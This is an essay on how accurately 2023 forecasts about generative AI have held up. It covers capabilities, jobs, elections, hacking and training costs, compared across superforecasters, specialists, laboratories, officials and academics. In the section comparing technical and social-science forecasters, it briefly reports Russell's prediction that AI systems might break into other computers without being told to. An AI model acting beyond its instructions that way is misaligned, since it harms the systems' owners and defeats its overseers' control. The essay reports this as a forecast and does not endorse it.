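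Officials saw a "realistic possibility", meaning a 40 to 50 percent chance, that generative AI would speed up work on some related technologies, including quantum computing and biotechnology. The percentage does not help because nobody can check the claim. They did not say how large the speed-up would be, and almost any use of a chatbot in a laboratory might count.

The officials gave probabilities mostly for claims about models and the companies that make them, and used "could" for claims about trust, terrorism and weapons. This was honest, because they had less evidence on those subjects. But it meant that a minister reading the assessment would have learned less about the harms that most needed a decision.

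### Specialists against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test of different kinds of forecaster. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, including subject specialists and superforecasters, answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Their answers predate ChatGPT, so they are not 2023 predictions, but they are from roughly the same time and many more of them had clear outcomes. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved.

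Both groups underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
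| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still thought them unlikely. The four questions were much the same, so someone who misjudged the pace of AI would miss all of them, and the misses do not count as four independent failures.

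Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the prediction-market company Hypermind predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13 percent by June 2022 and thought anything above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50 percent, according to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On the MMLU benchmark they expected 57 percent, and the result was 68 percent.

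Steinhardt's 2021 forecast for MATH had been even lower than theirs. A year later he published new forecasts for July 2023, as ranges with probabilities. The MATH and MMLU results both fell near the middle of what he expected. The MATH result was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result was at his 66th.

The specialists' advantage on AI did not hold across all 38 questions in the tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The climate technology questions probably explain part of this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters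 had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, although different specialists answered the two sets of questions.

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It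 was slightly better than the no-change rule but no better than extending the trend.

Taking a median works because individual errors partly cancel out, but it helps much less when everyone errs in the same direction. Both groups in the tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. By mid-2026, the most expensive known run had already cost more than that.

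The August 2023 essay on Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted that the largest training run would "probably cross $1 billion by 2025". That was too high, at least among runs whose costs outsiders can estimate, the most expensive of which cost hundreds of millions. Cottier and colleagues' 2024 projection, which extended the existing trend, came much closer than either forecast.

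The tournament also tested whether argument helps by giving participants a financial incentive, for four months, to persuade each other about the dangers AI might pose in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried than superforecasters at the start and that neither group moved much. The participants who were most accurate on the 38 early questions were as worried about the long run as the least accurate, so early accuracy did not settle the dispute either. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent probability and specialists 9 percent.

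### What AI researchers expected in October 2023

The largest set of dated probabilities from 2023 comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which emailed everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022. In all, 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. Each respondent estimated when four of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year.

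Half the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The others gave the chance of the event happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The wording of the question greatly affected the results. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

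AI Impacts ran a similar survey in 2016, and the accuracy of its forecasts is the best available guide to how much to trust these dates. Levermore (2023), in the version of his analysis on AI Impacts' website, gives the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, a little worse than the 0.19 he gives elsewhere. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the 32 tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers surveyed in 2016 had some idea which tasks AI would manage first. But AI advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in game-playing and robotics.

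Scoring these old forecasts takes judgement. On 1 March 2023 Levermore marked writing a good high school history essay as not yet achieved. GPT-4 came out two weeks later, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts the task as achieved in 2023, the year for which the survey had given even odds.

AI Impacts kept the essay task in its October 2023 survey. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists the tasks in the order the researchers expected AI to become able to do them, and the essay comes second, after writing simple Python code. These early forecasts were right, but AI could arguably do these and some other tasks in the survey already.

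The later dates are more revealing, even though none of them has arrived.

| Task | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it, without help | 2028 | Reached, judging by tests of AI engineering |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2028 | Probably reached |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No known example |
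| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Not reliably |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Probably feasible |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached, if some human help is allowed |

The evidence on fine-tuning comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that includes fine-tuning an older model. A score of 1 matches human experts, and Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 the best AI had scored 1.13 on five of the seven problems. Today's coding agents often finish jobs that would take a professional a day or more, so they could probably build a payment site too.

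The survey's biggest miss was in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. That month OpenAI also released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts described them in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026). The survey's wording requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so whether these results strictly count may depend on how much help the models had. But a few rounds of human advice would hardly explain a gap of 24 years.

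The researchers' forecast about their own profession has held up better so far, since they gave even odds of AI writing a good machine-learning paper only by 2042. Kirgis and colleagues reported in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026) that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The survey therefore got the order wrong as well as the dates, because it placed machine-learning papers eight years before solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics may have come first because a written proof is easier to check than the quality of a research paper.

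Researchers' forecast dates also changed a lot between surveys. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list by 2046, and AI Impacts puts the 2023 estimate at around 2030. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, the dates were later than in 2016. Many of those tasks involved games or robots, where progress had disappointed people.

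Like the British officials, the survey's respondents gave numerical forecasts for technology but vaguer answers about society. Asked about harms over the next thirty years, 86 percent thought that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 73 percent thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might have meant that a harm was likely, that it would be terrible, or both. Because of this ambiguity, later events can't show whether the answers were accurate.

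### Predicting test scores and predicting effects

Early in 2025 the forecasting group AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, both kinds of question. They made predictions for the end of that year, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
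| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only Cybench was badly off. The forecasts about the wider world were much worse. Revenue was nearly twice the predicted amount, and public concern was less than a third of the predicted level. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions.

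Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in several areas. The median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65 percent for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50 percent. Many respondents had thought that models would not give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so respondents had to predict both what the models could do and how OpenAI would rate them.

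A social effect needs several things to go right, or wrong, in turn. If an effect can occur only when a model has some ability and people use it, then

$$P(\text{effect})=P(\text{ability})\times P(\text{use}\mid\text{ability})\times P(\text{effect}\mid\text{use})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives the effect about an 8 percent chance. A forecaster who seriously misjudges the technology and puts the first probability at 0.7 would estimate 6 percent. A forecaster who gets the technology right but puts the third probability at 0.6 would estimate 23 percent. Altman made roughly the second mistake about the 2024 election. Experiments later confirmed that chatbots could change voters' minds, but he had overestimated how many voters would talk to one.

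Forecasters also get much less practice predicting social effects than test scores. New models produce new test scores every few weeks, and Steinhardt improved after only one bad year. American presidential elections happen every four years, and a serious biological attack may never happen. Even after an event, researchers can disagree about whether AI made any difference, as they do about the fall in hiring of young workers.

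## Which forecasters and which kinds of reasoning did better

The 2023 forecasts on the eight topics, from open models to biological weapons, received 62 verdicts. Those are enough to show how forecasts usually went wrong, but far too few to show which kind of forecaster did best.

### Counting the verdicts

The table counts each mixed team under the first kind of forecaster listed for it, and the leaked Google memo under the laboratories. "Others" covers American firms as a group, two IBM executives, the writer Nina Schick, the Internet Watch Foundation and the human rights organisation WITNESS. The table leaves out British officials' statements that came with official percentage ranges, because those have Brier scores instead.

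| Kind of forecaster | Forecasts | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Not yet due | Too vague to score | Share too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 64% |
| Laboratories | 13 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 38% |
| Academics | 14 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 71% |
| Think tanks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Government analysts and officials | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
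| Banks, consultancies and international bodies | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| Others | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| All | 62 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 37 | 60% |

Only 18 forecasts have a result. If each partial success counts as half, their success rate is 44 percent. The State of AI Report scored its own forecasts at 57 percent on the same basis.

Eight of the 37 vague claims described conditions in 2023, and the speakers may not have meant them as predictions. The government row looks worse than it should, because the British officials gave probabilities for other claims in the same document. Eleven of the vague claims fit later events, but the speakers deserve little credit because they set no date by which they could be wrong.

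Among the groups with at least four results, academics score 50 percent, laboratories 43 percent and legislators 38 percent. There are too few forecasts to make these differences meaningful. If Klobuchar's forecast about false voting information had counted as fully right, legislators would have tied with academics. The academics' two successes in four are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. A researcher would need about 95 scored forecasts from each group to have a four-in-five chance of telling a group that is right 60 percent of the time from one that is right 40 percent of the time.

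The laboratories' seven results come from only three people: four from Amodei, two from the memo's author and one from Altman. Amodei made more scorable forecasts than anyone else because he gave dates and amounts, so he had more chances to be wrong. Seven of the 18 results concern elections, including three of the legislators' four, so comparing legislators with laboratories largely means comparing election forecasts with forecasts about models.

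The 13 forecasts that failed or came only partly true nearly all erred in the same direction.

| Kind of forecaster | Too early | Too late | Too large | Too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratories | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Academics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The exception is the essay by Toner, Xiao and Ding, who underestimated how quickly Chinese laboratories would catch up. Whether a prediction was "too early" or "too large" is partly a matter of judgement, since an effect that fell short of the prediction in 2024 may still reach it later.

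The way the forecasts entered the public record partly explains this. Most were warnings that something would happen, and such a warning can hardly be wrong by being too mild. Senators also had little reason to invite a witness who expected little to change. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied political forecasting since the 1980s, describes a similar pressure in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. He says the media favour confident pundits with a strong story, who on average forecast worse than those who weigh both sides.

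### What studies of experts have found

Tetlock's 2005 book reported on tournaments in which political experts gave probabilities. When they were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, knowing a subject well increased their confidence more than their accuracy, and simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue predicted better than the experts did. The experts who did better, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while those he called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything.

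British politicians who favoured leaving the European Union cited the book as a reason to distrust experts, but Tetlock thinks many readers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 respectively (lower is better). They did no better at predicting which borders would change, with scores of 0.097 and 0.092. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the forecasters worked quickly. Still, the results suggest that how well experts forecast depends on the subject.

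The best evidence on officials' accuracy comes from Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. They were therefore more likely to believe a false statement than to dismiss a true one. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything.

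Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a useful gain for little effort, but the score was still worse than 0.25.

These were quick answers to a survey, and the evidence on more carefully considered forecasts is more mixed. Friedman cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found them too cautious. Studies of American intelligence forecasts found overconfidence in some areas but not in others. This may help explain why the British officials' written assessment in 2023 seems, if anything, slightly too cautious, while spoken testimony tended to be too alarmist. Like Friedman's officials, a witness answering a senator has little time to think. But the British sample has only four clear outcomes, too few to confirm this explanation.

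### Comparing ways of reasoning

The same forecasters sometimes reasoned in different ways, so it helps to sort forecasts by the reasoning behind them. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs' economists started from what AI could do. In October, they started from how slowly firms would adopt it, and only the October forecast has held up so far.

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote, "It's just a chatbot, dude." He argued that a language model could only talk, so it could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or by teaching them how. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he still thought this was probably right about the chatbots of early 2023. But he had missed that computer code is also a language, so the same kind of model could write software and run it with little human help.

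Where a forecast in the table had no deadline, "worked" means only that later events fit it.

| Way of reasoning | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a capability trend | Amodei expected open models to keep growing | Amodei expected training a model to cost several billion dollars by 2025 |
| Inferring harm directly from capability | The UK Government thought AI might carry out cyberattacks by itself | Russell expected tailored disinformation to work far better than broadcasting |
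| Treating exposure as loss | Young people's employment shrank in the occupations that Eloundou and colleagues scored as most exposed | Total employment in those occupations grew, despite headlines about 300 million jobs |
| Analogy with earlier technologies | Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that Photoshop had not ruined elections | LeCun expected AI to settle on an open platform, as the internet had |
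| Extending misuse already seen on a small scale | Klobuchar's bankers expected scammers to copy relatives' voices | The IWF warned that AI images could overwhelm the internet |
| Asking what else an attacker or employer needs | Goldman Sachs expected slow adoption by firms | Smith thought a chatbot would need people to act for it |
| Assuming a national lead will last | The United States is still ahead of China | Toner, Xiao and Ding put the lead at two or three years |

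One success and one failure for each kind of reasoning cannot show which kind works more often. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has similarly criticized debates over long-range forecasting, in which optimists list a few forecasts that look prescient and pessimists list a few that failed badly. These examples are more useful for showing when each kind of reasoning fails.

Extending a trend works only if the forecaster has the right rate. Amodei expected training costs to rise tenfold in a year, when they had been doubling or tripling each year. The pace of progress in AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Forecasters can also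 underestimate the pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains that early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He put many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued and those forecasts were too slow.

Forecasters who predicted harm directly from what models could do were right about hacking and wrong about elections, probably because a model can do more of the work of hacking alone. Software can find a weak computer, break into it and copy its files, but swaying an election also requires voters who want to listen. For the same reason, exposure scores are a better guide to which jobs AI will affect than to how many will disappear.

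Analogies worked better when the mechanism behind the earlier case also applied to generative AI. Altman and the three misinformation researchers both compared AI fakes with Photoshop, but Altman thought AI would be much more powerful, while the researchers argued that voters' limited attention had protected elections before and expected it to do so again. LeCun's analogy with the internet was weaker because computers on the internet need shared protocols to communicate, while two people can use different chatbots without trouble, so there has been little pressure to settle on one open model.

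Forecasters who extrapolated from existing misuse were usually right about the kind of harm, but wrong about its size or unable to estimate it. Predicting the kind of harm this way is fairly safe because the first cases prove that someone wants to cause it and can, but those cases rarely show how many other people do.

Some of the best forecasts, including those of Goldman Sachs and of Simon, Altay and Mercier, came from asking what a predicted effect would require besides generative AI. The weakness of this approach is that the missing requirement may later be met. In 2023 a model needed a person to run its code, and a propagandist needed to build an audience. By 2026 AI agents were running code for hours by themselves, and a single chatbot had more than a billion weekly users. Practical laboratory skill has proved harder to replace, at least up to the mid-2025 trial. Forecasters who rely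 on a bottleneck should therefore say what would remove it.

Forecasters who expected a lasting American lead were partly right. China has not overtaken the United States, and they correctly identified what Chinese laboratories lacked, but they wrongly assumed that imitation would be slow.

### Were technical people right about capabilities and social scientists about effects?

On 26 May 2026, Sam Altman told a Sydney conference by video link that OpenAI's predictions about the technology had been "roughly right" and those about its social and economic effects "pretty wrong", according to Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he meant predictions made around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by 2026 and was "delighted to be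 wrong".

Some of the record suggests that technical experts were better at predicting the technology and social scientists were better at predicting its effects. Bengio, a computer scientist, was right about the price of fine-tuning. Simon, Altay and Mercier, who study media and psychology, were right about the 2024 elections, and the ILO's researchers have so far been right that AI would assist more workers than it replaced.

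But Altman's account of himself is hard to check, because the expectation he judged was not in his May 2023 Senate testimony, which gave no number of lost jobs. He may also have been less wrong than he thinks. According to payroll records, employment of young Americans fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, roughly the entry-level office jobs he had in mind, although researchers disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI. He also said that the risk "still may" materialise, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction* reports.

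There is much less support for the claim that technical people were right about capabilities. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked 740 AI researchers when AI would be able to do the 32 tasks from its 2016 survey. Alexander, writing in Asterisk, found that AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 panel expected. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of success so soon at less than 10 percent. ChatGPT managed five of the tasks about three months after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

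Forecasts about mathematics were no better. Respondents to the October 2023 survey gave even odds of AI solving a famous open problem by 2050. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054. The forecast had moved later, although the event was less than two years away. The memo, also written by a technical person, was wrong that many cheap tunings would make up for a model's small size.

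Some technical people were right about effects. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan correctly predicted that open models would not cause a wave of election misinformation, and Russell foresaw that AI systems might break into other computers without being told to. Social scientists made mistakes too. The political scientist Ding, in an essay with Toner and Xiao, greatly overstated China's lag. The economists and media researchers who expected modest effects mostly set no deadlines, so they could rarely be proved wrong.

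Some forecasts underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd and most other forecasters, however, correctly expected little change in employment or national output by now.

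Several sceptics who looked right in 2023 have looked less accurate since. Smith is the clearest case, because he reviewed his own argument and named the step he had missed. Marcus sensibly told the Senate in 2023 that nobody knew when AI would replace large numbers of workers. But in July 2025 he called a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics, made by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. People who doubted in 2023 that language models would help hackers much were right for about two years.

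### Interests, precautions and the choice of date

Many forecasters stood to gain from being believed. The clearest case of a wrong forecast that served the forecaster's interest is the 90 percent figure for synthetic content, which seems to have come from the head of a company that sells AI video. Amodei's high estimates of training costs suited his company, which was raising billions from investors, and LeCun's case for open models suited Meta.

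However, a forecaster's interests do not reliably predict their mistakes. The Google employee who wrote the memo argued against his employer's position and was still too optimistic about open models. Todd found that from early 2025 to late 2026 company leaders were only slightly too fast, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Superforecasters, who had no product to sell, underestimated progress more than the AI experts did. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that nuclear specialists would exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons because it made their work seem important. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than the non-specialists.

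Interests also don't explain why similar companies disagree. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasts Altman's reassurance with a speech the same week by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Both companies sell chatbots and coding tools to the same kinds of customers. Either message might help a company, since one calms customers and regulators and the other makes the product sound powerful, which is a good reason to judge a forecast by its argument and record instead of its motive. The question is still open for the banks and consultancies, because only one of their forecasts has a result.

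Few of the 13 errors were plausibly correct warnings that failed because people took precautions. The strongest candidates are Amodei's two forecasts about biological weapons, because Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before the three-year period he forecast was over. Leaving both out would raise the laboratories' success rate from 43 to 50 percent, the same as the academics'. Companies also added safeguards against election fakes, but these were too easy to avoid to explain why so few fakes spread.

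Success rates depend heavily on the scoring date. The five main claims about AI and hacking, scored in the same way, have a success rate of 10 percent at the end of 2024, 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 70 percent in December 2026. That 60-point rise is much larger than the gap between any two groups with at least four results. Tetlock told Wharton's interviewer that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, and the hacking forecasts fit the short-term part of that pattern well.

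Forecasters' scores depend on luck as well as timing. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their old forecasts as if history had gone slightly differently. Specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had taken place. A single biological attack, or an election clearly decided by a fake, would similarly change the verdicts on the 2023 warnings.

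The tally will also change when three World Economic Forum forecasts fall due at the end of 2027. Banks, consultancies and international bodies will have the best record of any group if all three come true (four successes in four) and the worst if all three fail (one in four).
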